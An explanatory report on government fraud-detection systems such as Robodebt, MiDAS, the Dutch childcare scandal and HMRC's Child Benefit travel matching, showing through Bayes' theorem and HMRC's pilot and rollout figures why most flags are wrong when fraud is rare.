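# Base rates and false accusations in government fraud detection by algorithm and AI

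## How a government system turns data into a fraud accusation

Governments pay benefits to millions of people based on what those people report about their income, their household and where they live. Some reports are false, and others have gone out of date. To find the payments that should have stopped, agencies run software over their claim records and pick out the cases that look wrong. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, has done this since at least 2010, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which pieces together the department's methods from 51 freedom-of-information requests.

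Fraud-detection software flags claims or people for checking. A finding is a later, official decision that somebody owes money or has committed fraud. Several governments turned flags into findings with little checking, and so demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people without good grounds.

### Why governments use these systems

Governments lose money to fraud and error in benefit payments. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years.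 In the United States, criminals took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic, according to an official estimate cited in *Code and Consequences* (2026) by the law professor Michele Gilman. That was 11 to 15% of the programme's total payments, and much of it went to gangs who used stolen identities to file claims in several states at once.

No agency has the staff to go through millions of claims by hand. An agency could instead ask every claimant to prove eligibility again at regular intervals. HMRC considered this, but judged that enquiries guided by data would trouble fewer than 1% of recipients rather than all of them. With universal checks, some eligible families would presumably lose their money for failing to return a form. From a pilot in 2024, HMRC also estimated that its new check would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the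 £3 that the British government usually expects from such work.

Gilman accepts that governments must fight organised theft, but she argues that before the pandemic most of what American agencies called fraud was honest error under complicated rules, or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. If she is right, the size of the pandemic losses is a weak argument for searching ordinary claimants' records, since a gang with a stolen identity may well file more consistent paperwork than a waitress with changing shifts.

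### Five systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and compared the income benefit recipients reported with tax office figures. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people.

The Dutch tax authority adopted an automated system in 2013 to pick out childcare benefit claims with a supposedly high risk of fraud. Officials accused as many as 30,000 parents and made them repay benefits, often thousands of euros each. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

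Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013 to search for discrepancies between records from different sources. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency charged over 40,000 people with fraud.

In 2025 HMRC matched Child Benefit claims against airline passenger records to find parents who had moved abroad. Between August and October it opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended their payments.

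The fifth system belongs to the DWP, which matches claims against records from other agencies and private companies. Since 2022 it has also used machine learning to score claims for risk. In reply to a September 2022 parliamentary question, the department said it had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them.

These totals count different things (debts, accusations, enquiries and suspensions), so they can't be used to rank the cases. The Australian figure leaves out people whose debts rested on payslips or bank statements; the class action over Robodebt covered about 648,000 people. The Dutch count is the least settled. According to *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the broadcaster Hart van Nederland's summary of reporting by the newspaper NRC, the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims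 when it awarded compensation. The number of parents compensated is therefore not a reliable measure of how many were falsely accused.

### From claim to penalty

The process begins when a person applies for a benefit. The applicant reports the facts the benefit depends on and must report any changes. In some schemes, the payment can be corrected long afterward. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), a site on constitutional law, Dutch childcare allowances were provisional, conditional advances. A later check could therefore turn money a family had already spent into a debt.

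The agency then compares the claim with other data. For its 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office flagged to HMRC those whom airline data showed as out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC's 2025 rollout searched back five years, Michigan searched back six, and Australia searched back to 2010.

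An official may look at the flag before anyone contacts the claimant. In the pilot, experienced HMRC staff searched payroll records for signs that the person still had a job in Britain, and dropped 12% of the matches on that basis. At the DWP, flagged claims go to at least one caseworker. In Michigan, the process had no human involvement for almost two years.

The agency then contacts the person. In 2025, HMRC wrote to tell parents that their payments had stopped and gave them a month to prove that they lived in Britain, using return tickets, a letter from the school, bank statements and a summary of their medical record. Michigan's agency posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account at this stage, without sending a letter, and allowed ten days for an answer.

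An agency may suspend payments before the claimant has had a chance to reply, as HMRC did in 2025. Since March 2026 HMRC has given people a month to reply first. Supporters of automation want to replace "pay and chase", in which the agency pays first and recovers wrong payments later, with "predict and prevent", in which it blocks doubtful payments before they go out. *The Shakedown State* (2022), an essay from the American privacy group EPIC, describes a case of this in California. In December 2020 the state hired a company to review 10 million unemployment claims. The company's software flagged 1.1 million of them, and the state stopped payment on them all without notice. Australia's Robodebt scheme dealt mostly with money already paid, so there was less to suspend. Instead, the government demanded that people explain the gap between two income figures.

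The agency then makes its finding. If the claimant's evidence satisfies an official, payment resumes or the matter closes. In all three of these schemes, claimants who did not answer had a decision made against them. HMRC ended the benefit, Australia declared a debt, and in Michigan the software itself entered a finding of fraud.

The government may then impose a penalty, usually when it has found fraud. Michigan demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, and many people faced bills between $10,000 and $50,000. To collect debts, the Australian government took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. Michigan seized tax refunds and part of people's wages.

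The appeal is the last step. A British claimant can appeal only after requesting a Mandatory Reconsideration, in which the department reviews its own decision. Michigan gave people thirty days from the finding to appeal. Agencies sometimes collect the money before an appeal is decided, and Michigan later agreed to a $55 million settlement with people who had to repay while their appeals were still open.

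### Matches, rules and risk scores

Data matching and fixed rules are two of the three techniques that produce the flags. Data matching compares records from two sources and flags the mismatches. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote in advance, such as an absence of 12 weeks or longer. Government systems usually combine the two, because somebody has to decide how large a mismatch must be before it counts.

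To build a risk score, developers use a program to find the combinations of characteristics associated with bad claims in a set of past claims with known outcomes. The program then scores each new claim by how closely it resembles the bad ones, and the agency sends the highest scorers for checking. The DWP's Advances Model does this for people who request a loan in the first month of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Currie and Spring found four more models in trials, on undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital.

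A person suspected because of a data match can dispute a specific fact. If an airline record shows a flight, for example, a parent can show that she cancelled it. A risk score contains no such fact, only a resemblance to other cases, which no document can disprove. Claimants may not know whether they face a match or a score, since Currie and Spring found that the DWP's papers often use "data matching", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably.

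Robodebt and MiDAS did not use modern AI. Robodebt's core calculation divided a year's earnings by 26 to get an assumed income for each fortnight. Gilman calls the MiDAS algorithm "rudimentary" and finds machine learning only in the Dutch system. HMRC's travel check matched travel against a 12-week rule. Two of the worst cases of mass false accusation therefore came from simple, readable rules, and AI was not to blame for them.

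### Fraud and error, flags and findings

Fraud is deliberate deception, while error is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency. A mother who forgets to report that her son has left school and a man who invents a child both receive money they should not have, and official loss figures often combine the two. HMRC's £270 million figure includes both fraud and error, and most of it arises because people did not report a change in their circumstances. When HMRC closed its enquiries from 2025, it counted fraudulent and incorrect claims in a single category.

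After an error, a person normally repays the money they should not have received, but after a finding of fraud they may also face a fine, disqualification from the benefit and a criminal charge. Michigan brought charges against 186 people and later dropped them, and others found that "fraud" appeared on background checks when they applied for jobs. A debt can carry the same stigma even without a finding of fraud. Robodebt notices claimed that people owed money, yet the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the ruling on an earlier settlement, records that many recipients felt shame at being branded "welfare cheats".

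A second distinction, independent of the first, is between a wrong flag and a wrong finding. A wrong flag is a flag on somebody who was entitled to the money, while a wrong finding is an official decision that a person owes money or committed fraud when they did not. A wrong flag may not affect the claimant. In HMRC's pilot, parents whom staff cleared using payroll records never received a letter. A wrong flag does more harm when the agency stops payments before asking questions, as happened to thousands of eligible parents in 2025. A wrong finding is worse still, because the debt stands until somebody overturns it. A correct flag can also lead to a wrong finding if the agency declares fraud when a person was overpaid because of an honest mistake.

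### Four measures, and one more

Judging how well a system flags claimants requires comparing its flags with the truth. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency runs its software on 100 claimants and someone later establishes, without error, who was eligible.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Eligible | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all the people checked who are ineligible, which in this table is 10 in 100. Sensitivity is the share of ineligible people whom the system flags, here 8 out of 10. The false positive rate is the share of eligible people whom it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are ineligible, here 8 out of 17, a little under half.

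The likelihood ratio, 8 in this example, is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is ineligible by this ratio. The ratio measures how strong the flag is as evidence, but not how likely the person was to be ineligible before being flagged.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 8 ineligible people the system flagged. Sensitivity is the share of all ineligible people whom the system flagged. Precision is the share of people sent a letter who were ineligible, and an official needs to know it before stopping anyone's payments. Precision also depends on what the agency means to prove. If only one of those 8 people intended to deceive, the same 17 flags have a precision of 8 in 17 for detecting overpayments and 1 in 17 for detecting fraud.

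## Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

In the example of 100 claimants, 10 of whom were ineligible, a little under half of the flags were right. If only 2 had been ineligible, about one flag in seven would have been right with the same software and settings, because there would have been far fewer ineligible people to find and slightly more eligible people to flag by mistake.

### Counting the flags

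Even fairly accurate software can flag more eligible people than ineligible ones when few claimants are ineligible. Suppose an agency checks 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 20,000 (2%) are ineligible, using software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The software flags 18,000 of the ineligible claimants and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 eligible claimants.

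| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 flags, 18,000 are correct, a precision of 27%, so nearly three in four of the people flagged are entitled to their money. The software still classifies 949,000 of the million claimants correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate, because 98% of claimants are eligible.

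The same count works for any numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then the right flags are a share *b × s* of all claimants and the wrong flags are a share *(1 − b) × f*. In these terms:

precision = *b × s* / (*b × s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The formula doesn't include the number of claimants, so checking more people at the same base rate doesn't change precision, but it raises the number of wrong flags in proportion.

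With a base rate of 0.2%, only 2,000 of the million claimants are ineligible. The software flags 1,800 of them, along with 49,900 of the 998,000 eligible claimants. Precision falls to about 3.5% because the number of correct flags drops by nine-tenths while the number of wrong flags barely changes.

The same arithmetic applies wherever someone searches a large population for something rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example: if 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and mammograms have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example for software that detects AI-written essays. With a false positive rate of 5% and 1% of essays written by AI, 95 of 590 flags are right, or about 16%. When AI has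 written half of the essays, 95% of the same detector's flags are right.

### The odds form

Dividing the right flags by the wrong flags, instead of by all flags, gives a simpler version of the theorem:

odds after a flag = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *s* / *f*

The first fraction is the odds, before the check, that a claimant was ineligible. The second is the likelihood ratio. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 49 and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49. That is 18 chances in 67, or 27%, as before. At a base rate of 0.2%, the odds start at 1 to 499 and a flag raises them to 18 to 499.

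The odds form separates the software's contribution from the population's. A likelihood ratio of 18 is respectable evidence in both cases, and the software's developers can measure it without knowing how common fraud is. Precision depends on both the software and the population. If the developers tested their program on a file in which half the cases were known to be fraudulent, its precision would be 95%. When the agency ran it on ordinary claimants, its precision would be 27%.

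### How strong a flag has to be

An agency can also start with the precision it wants and calculate the highest false positive rate that would achieve it. For half of its flags to be right, it can make only one wrong flag for each right one. In the example, that allows 18,000 wrong flags among 980,000 eligible people, a false positive rate of 1.8%. For 90% to be right, the limit is one wrong flag for every nine right ones, which allows 2,000 wrong flags, a rate of 0.2%.

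| Wanted precision | Likelihood ratio needed | Wrong flags allowed | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 54,000 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 49 | 18,000 | 1.8% |
| 75% | 147 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 441 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

These ceilings assume a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%. At a base rate of 0.2% they are about ten times lower, so even a precision of 50% requires a false positive rate below 0.18%. Catching more of the ineligible claimants doesn't help much. At the 2% base rate, software that caught all 20,000 and still flagged 5% of eligible people would have a precision of 29%.

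*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this reasoning to the tools that American courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence if released before trial. In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts the ratios of current tools at about 2 to 6. In public data from Broward County, Florida, the "high risk" label of COMPAS, a commercial tool, had a ratio of 4.3. The label was right 47% of the time because the data used a broad definition of violent reoffending, with a base rate of 17.3%. At a base rate of 3%, a label with the same ratio would be right 12% of the time.

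Pollanen's bound holds for every method of sorting people into two groups, including human judgement. Rescaling the scores so that the stated probabilities match actual outcomes does not weaken the bound, because people stay in the same order and the same people end up above the corresponding cutoff. The strongest objection is that courts detain the most dangerous defendants, who then have no chance to reoffend, so the true base rate may be higher than the recorded one. Pollanen answers that even a base rate of 6% would call for a ratio of about 16.

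Benefit checks may do better than the court tools. Courts try to predict a future act, while a benefit agency looks for a fact that already exists and may have left a record. A death certificate for a person who is still drawing a pension must have a very high likelihood ratio, perhaps in the hundreds, with the exceptions due to clerical mistakes and shared names. A risk score based on the characteristics of past cases is more like the court tools. An agency can learn which sort of flag it has only by checking a sample of cases and counting the results.

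### Flagging more people

An agency that uses a risk score has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a case. If the score is any good, ineligible claimants are more common near the top, so each time the agency lowers the threshold, a smaller share of the newly flagged people are ineligible. The next table shows invented thresholds for one score, with the example used so far in the third row.

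| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 0.3% | 6,000 | 2,940 | 67% |
| High | 60% | 1.5% | 12,000 | 14,700 | 45% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| Low | 96% | 15% | 19,200 | 147,000 | 12% |

The last step down adds 1,200 correct flags and 98,000 wrong ones. Only 1.2% of these extra flags are correct, less than the 2% the agency would get by picking names at random. The overall precision of 12% hides this because it averages these flags with the stronger ones. A manager whose targets count only the overpayments found would still see the total go up.

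Developers often describe a score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. AUC covers all thresholds at once and does not change with the base rate, so you can tell little from it about how often a flag is right. Pollanen shows that with an AUC of about 0.70, a flag is right about 70% of the time when the base rate is 50%, 25% when it is 10%, and 10% when it is 3%.

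### Base-rate neglect

The arithmetic is simple, but people who know all the numbers often get the answer wrong. They usually give too little weight to how common something is once they have specific evidence about the case at hand, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the second group, however informative a description is, so if the first group answers 50%, the second should answer about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%. Without a description, participants used the base rates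 correctly and answered 30% and 70%. One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing that pointed to either profession, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave participants a problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 15 to 85 by the witness's 80 to 20 gives odds of 12 to 17, so the chance that the cab was Green is 41%. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about a tenth of participants came close to 41%. Most participants were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem who met the problem in their entrance exams,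 so they had good reason to try hard.

Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore a base rate when it seems irrelevant to the case. To test this, she kept the numbers and changed the story. A plant has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns, and an imperfect instrument points to the other one. Here the base rate seems to be about a particular motor, and people's median estimate of the chance that the indicated motor was at fault was 40%. If Bar-Hillel is right, an official who sees a flag on a named claimant is likely to ignore the base rate, as the people who read about the cabs did, because it seems to be about everybody else. She also noted warnings from the 1970s about a similar search, in which American companies gave lie-detector tests to whole workforces although only a fraction of the employees had done anything wrong.

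Later researchers have disagreed about how general base-rate neglect is. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy". He found that people almost always give base rates some weight, and give them more when they learn them from experience or see them as frequencies. According to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, neglect in the lawyer and engineer problem shrinks considerably when participants watch the random draw or carry it out themselves. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a wider range of problems than the usual ones with very rare conditions. They found neglect on average there too, but participants were split between those who ignored the base rate almost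 entirely and those who used it almost entirely. An agency may therefore have both kinds of caseworker reading the same flags.

Koehler also objected that real-life base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, which makes it inappropriate to apply Bayes' theorem mechanically. The objection is fair for benefit fraud, since an agency may have only a rough idea of how many claimants are ineligible. It is sensible, then, to do the calculation for a range of base rates. In the example, a base rate between 0.2% and 2% gives a precision between 3.5% and 27%, so a flag is more likely to be wrong than right anywhere in that range.

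Experience corrects the mistake slowly. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people a problem with the same numbers as the cab problem (correct answer 41%) and showed them the true outcome after each of 200 rounds. Their average estimate fell from 64% to 54%. Another group, who were not told the base rate or the accuracy of the signal, reached 46% from the outcomes alone. The researchers conclude that people who begin with a confident wrong answer pay less attention to the outcomes that follow. Participants who knew the numbers got down to 44% when the screen tallied past outcomes for them. Caseworkers who see a series of cleared claims may likewise learn little from them unless somebody keeps count.

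Trained professionals can also misjudge how likely a flag is to be right. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the base rate of breast cancer in a group of patients, the hit rate and false alarm rate of a computer detection system, and the system's result for one mammogram. The radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 percentage points on average. The base rate had no significant effect on their answers, even though they saw it as both a frequency (5 in 1,000) and a fraction. They took account of the false alarm rate, and Branch and colleagues found that base-rate neglect alone could not explain the errors. The task was artificial, since the radiologists never saw the mammogram.

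In a small experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of an AI tool. One version of the tool was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Its skewed advice and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other, while a version trained on balanced data helped reduce that neglect. None of these experiments used benefit officials, so we don't know how common base-rate neglect is among them.

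### The prosecutor's fallacy

Lawyers are familiar with a similar mistake, which is to confuse how likely an innocent person is to be flagged with how likely a flagged person is to be innocent. In the example of a million claimants, the first probability is 5% and the second is 73%. An official makes this mistake on hearing that the software wrongly flags only one eligible person in twenty and concluding that a flagged person is 95% likely to be ineligible. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026), a paper on the psychology of base rates, says doctors make the same mistake when they confuse how often sick people test positive with how often people who test positive are sick.

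The term "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from Thompson and Schumann's *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025). Thompson and Schumann asked undergraduates to judge how likely a suspect was to be guilty from written evidence that included the frequency of a matching characteristic. Students who saw the statistic worded as a conditional probability tended to make errors that favoured the prosecution.

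The classic example is DNA evidence. An expert testifies that one person in 10,000 shares the DNA profile found at the scene, and the prosecutor tells the jury that the chance the defendant is innocent is one in 10,000. But in a city of a million people, about 100 would match by coincidence. If the police found the defendant only by searching a database of everyone in the city and have no other evidence, the chance that they have the right person is about 1%. 600 Camp's law blog post *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* reports that a prosecutor made this mistake in a case that reached an American appeals court in 2023, though the court did not overturn the verdict on that ground. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* summarises another case, in which an appeals court held that the trial judge should have excluded expert testimony of this kind.

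Data matching resembles a search through a DNA database. A detective who orders a DNA test usually already has some reason to suspect the person, which raises the odds of guilt before the result comes in. An agency that runs every claimant through its software has no such reason, so its starting odds for each claimant come only from the base rate of fraud.

### Two figures that invite misreading

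A base rate is a share of people, but the published loss figures that officials may use for it are shares of money. HMRC estimates that it overpaid 2.0% of Child Benefit spending in 2024-25. The share of claimants who were ineligible would also be 2.0% only if the average ineligible claimant was overpaid by exactly as much as the average claimant received.

Take a hypothetical benefit that pays a million people an average of £1,000 a year and loses 2% of its spending, or £20 million. The number of people behind that loss depends on how much each of them received in error. With the software from the example, precision depends on it too:

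| Average overpayment | People overpaid | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250 | 80,000 | 8% | 61% |
| £1,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 27% |
| £4,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 8% |

A 2% loss is consistent with a system in which most flags are right and with one in which more than nine in ten are wrong. If the loss includes honest errors as well as fraud, an even smaller share of flags identify a fraudster.

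A department may also announce a multiple, for example that its software is three times better than random selection at finding bad claims. How often the software's flags are right then depends on the base rate. If random checks find that 30% of claims are bad, the flags are right 90% of the time. If they find 2%, the flags are right 6% of the time, and if they find 0.2%, 0.6% of the time. The multiple can even rise as precision falls. In the example, at a base rate of 2%, the software has a precision of 27% and is about 13 times better than random selection. At a base rate of 0.2%, the same software is about 17 times better, but 96 or 97 of every 100 flags are wrong. The multiple helps an agency decide where to send a limited number of investigators, which is a different decision from whether to stop somebody's payments.

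### What a wrong flag costs

Agencies need not wait until most of their flags are right before they flag anybody. As long as a check is imperfect and fraud is rare, many flags will be wrong, and an agency that refused to accept this would have to stop looking for fraud. A precision of 27% can be a good result if a flag leads only to an official opening a file, as it did for the parents whom HMRC cleared in its pilot.

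The official check determines how many of the 49,000 wrong flags become wrong findings. Suppose it confirms all 18,000 right flags. If it also clears 99% of the wrong ones, 490 eligible people have a finding against them, and 97% of the findings are right. If it clears only 70%, the same software leads to 14,700 wrong findings, and 55% of the findings are right. The check helps most when it uses evidence that the flag did not, because independent evidence multiplies the odds a second time.

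In the European Union, airlines must give the authorities their booking records, and software compares the records with police databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that the system produces 500,000 wrong flags a year. The estimate assumes an accuracy of 99.9%, but nobody outside the authorities can measure the real figure because the law keeps it secret. If there were 1,000 genuine suspects among the passengers and the software caught all of them, about one flag in 500 would be right.

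EU law deals with this by requiring a human to review each match before the police act on it. Wernick and colleagues object that the EU's highest court relied on this review without considering how many wrong flags a low base rate produces, and that there is no information on how accurate the reviewers are. They also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, using a favourable scenario in which officers always recognised innocent passengers. On average, respondents would accept wrong flags on about 13% of air passengers for the sake of security. The researchers calculate that at roughly that rate, officers across the EU would have to review about 140,000 passengers by hand every day.

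## How often flags have been wrong in practice

Measuring the precision of a working system requires counting the people it flagged and how many of them turned out to be ineligible. Either count can mislead, because an agency may leave out people it flagged and quickly cleared, and "ineligible" may mean only that an official decided so. Both problems arose in HMRC's search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. Its counts are unusually full because auditors and MPs examined them.

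### The Child Benefit pilot

In the 2024 pilot, the Home Office checked HMRC's 200,000 randomly chosen claimants against a year of airline records and returned 4,262 matches for absences of 12 weeks or longer. HMRC set aside 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or no longer receiving the benefit. Staff dropped another 527 because payroll records pointed to a continuing job in Britain. They opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and suspended their payments. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC judged 2,245 of them ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

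HMRC reported a success rate of 61%, or 2,245 of 3,656 enquiries. That figure measures the airline match and the employment check together. The match alone had a precision of 54%, or 2,245 of the 4,183 people who remained before the employment check, so it wrongly flagged 1,938 people.

Even so, the match rarely flagged an eligible person. It wrongly flagged 1,938 of the roughly 197,700 claimants who were not judged ineligible, or just under 1%. Nearly half the matches were still wrong because so few claimants had left the country. The pilot found 2,245 in 200,000, a base rate of 1.1%, or odds of about 1 to 88. If the match caught every parent who had gone, it multiplied those odds by about 100, to slightly better than even. On the same assumption, it would have been right 92% of the time if one claimant in ten had moved abroad. Nobody knows how many departed parents it missed, so the true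 base rate may be higher and the match weaker as evidence, but the precision of 54% comes from a direct count and does not depend on this.

At the pilot's rates, a search of all 6.9 million families would find about 77,000 ineligible claimants and wrongly match about 67,000 eligible ones. In its plan for the full scheme, HMRC assumed a similar number of ineligible claims, 75,000 over five years.

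HMRC compared its 61% with the 50% it found in other Child Benefit enquiries and about 40% in tax credits, an income top-up it used to run, and concluded that suspending payments at the start of an enquiry was justified. But 39% of the families whose payments it suspended in the pilot were eligible, and they went without the money while they proved it. Suspending payments affects a family far more than opening a file does, so 61% was a weak basis for it.

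### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC scaled the scheme up from August 2025. The Home Office returned 40,537 matches, and HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 of them before it stopped. The results were worse than the pilot's:

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | Share | First rollout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 | 54% | 9,010 | 38% |
| Judged eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 34% | 8,829 | 37% |
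| Cleared by the employment check | 527 | 13% | 5,327 | 22% |
| Undecided | 0 | 0% | 628 | 3% |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 100% | 23,794 | 100% |

In total, 14,156 of the people whose payments HMRC suspended in the rollout, or 59%, were eligible or had evidence of a job in Britain. The National Audit Office's announcement of its audit, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants with suspended payments. That number fits the 8,829 in the table and seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the employment check later cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

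After the pilot, HMRC moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. It also hired temporary staff, because the experienced tax credits staff it had planned to use were not available in time. Payroll records take some judgement to read because, for example, a company director can stay on a British payroll while living abroad, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for newcomers. Operational staff, analysts and policy officials agreed to move the check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that the aim was to streamline the process and that officials had wrongly judged that the move would have no material effect, according to the transcript of his evidence, the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026).

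HMRC also sent a longer letter to anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner, and it made a wrong flag harder to clear. HMRC did not test it, and believes most claimants in the rollout received it.

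The last change, from searching 12 months of travel in the pilot to five years in the rollout, was an accident. HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period brought in parents whose absence from Britain ended before their child was born and so could not affect their claim.

The missing employment check explains only part of the fall in precision. Had HMRC run the check first, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries and found 9,010 ineligible claimants, or 49%, compared with 61% in the pilot. HMRC says the remaining gap arose because, once complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the claimants HMRC cleared were ineligible, and the rollout's precision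 was somewhat higher than 38%.

### Gaps in the travel records

The travel data came mostly from passenger details that airlines must send to the government before departure. These details include people who booked and then missed the flight. Britain does not collect border-control data from people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its records of arrivals. A parent could appear to have emigrated because an airline had listed her on an outward flight and those systems had no record of her return. The Home Office warned HMRC from the start that the data could not establish where anyone lived.

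*HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, from the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes one mother who turned back at the departure gate when her child had an epileptic seizure and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she should have flown to Portugal. Other parents had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, which the search did not cover. The National Audit Office also lists travel records attached to the wrong person among the errors.

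The gap was widest in Northern Ireland. Many people there use Dublin airport and drive home across an open land border, so British airline data doesn't record their return. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reports that HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland and found 82 of the claimants ineligible. Precision there was 10%, about a quarter of the figure for the whole rollout, although the same match had produced the flags. Excluding these cases would raise the rollout's precision by only about one percentage point.

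Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to expose the problem. But if close to nine in ten of those were wrongly flagged, sorting the results by region would have revealed it.

### Why an early count came out below 5%

In January 2026, few of the suspended claimants appeared to have been claiming wrongly. Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, said in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, that HMRC had found 1,109 of the 23,794 non-compliant and that 5,637 enquiries were still open. That is 4.7%, though The Detail reported 4.3%, using a count of 1,019 that looks like a misprint of 1,109. When the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, heard how low the share was, she said it was "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks replied that the final share would probably settle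 between 30% and 50%.

He was right, as the later figures from Marks show:

| End of month | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
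| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

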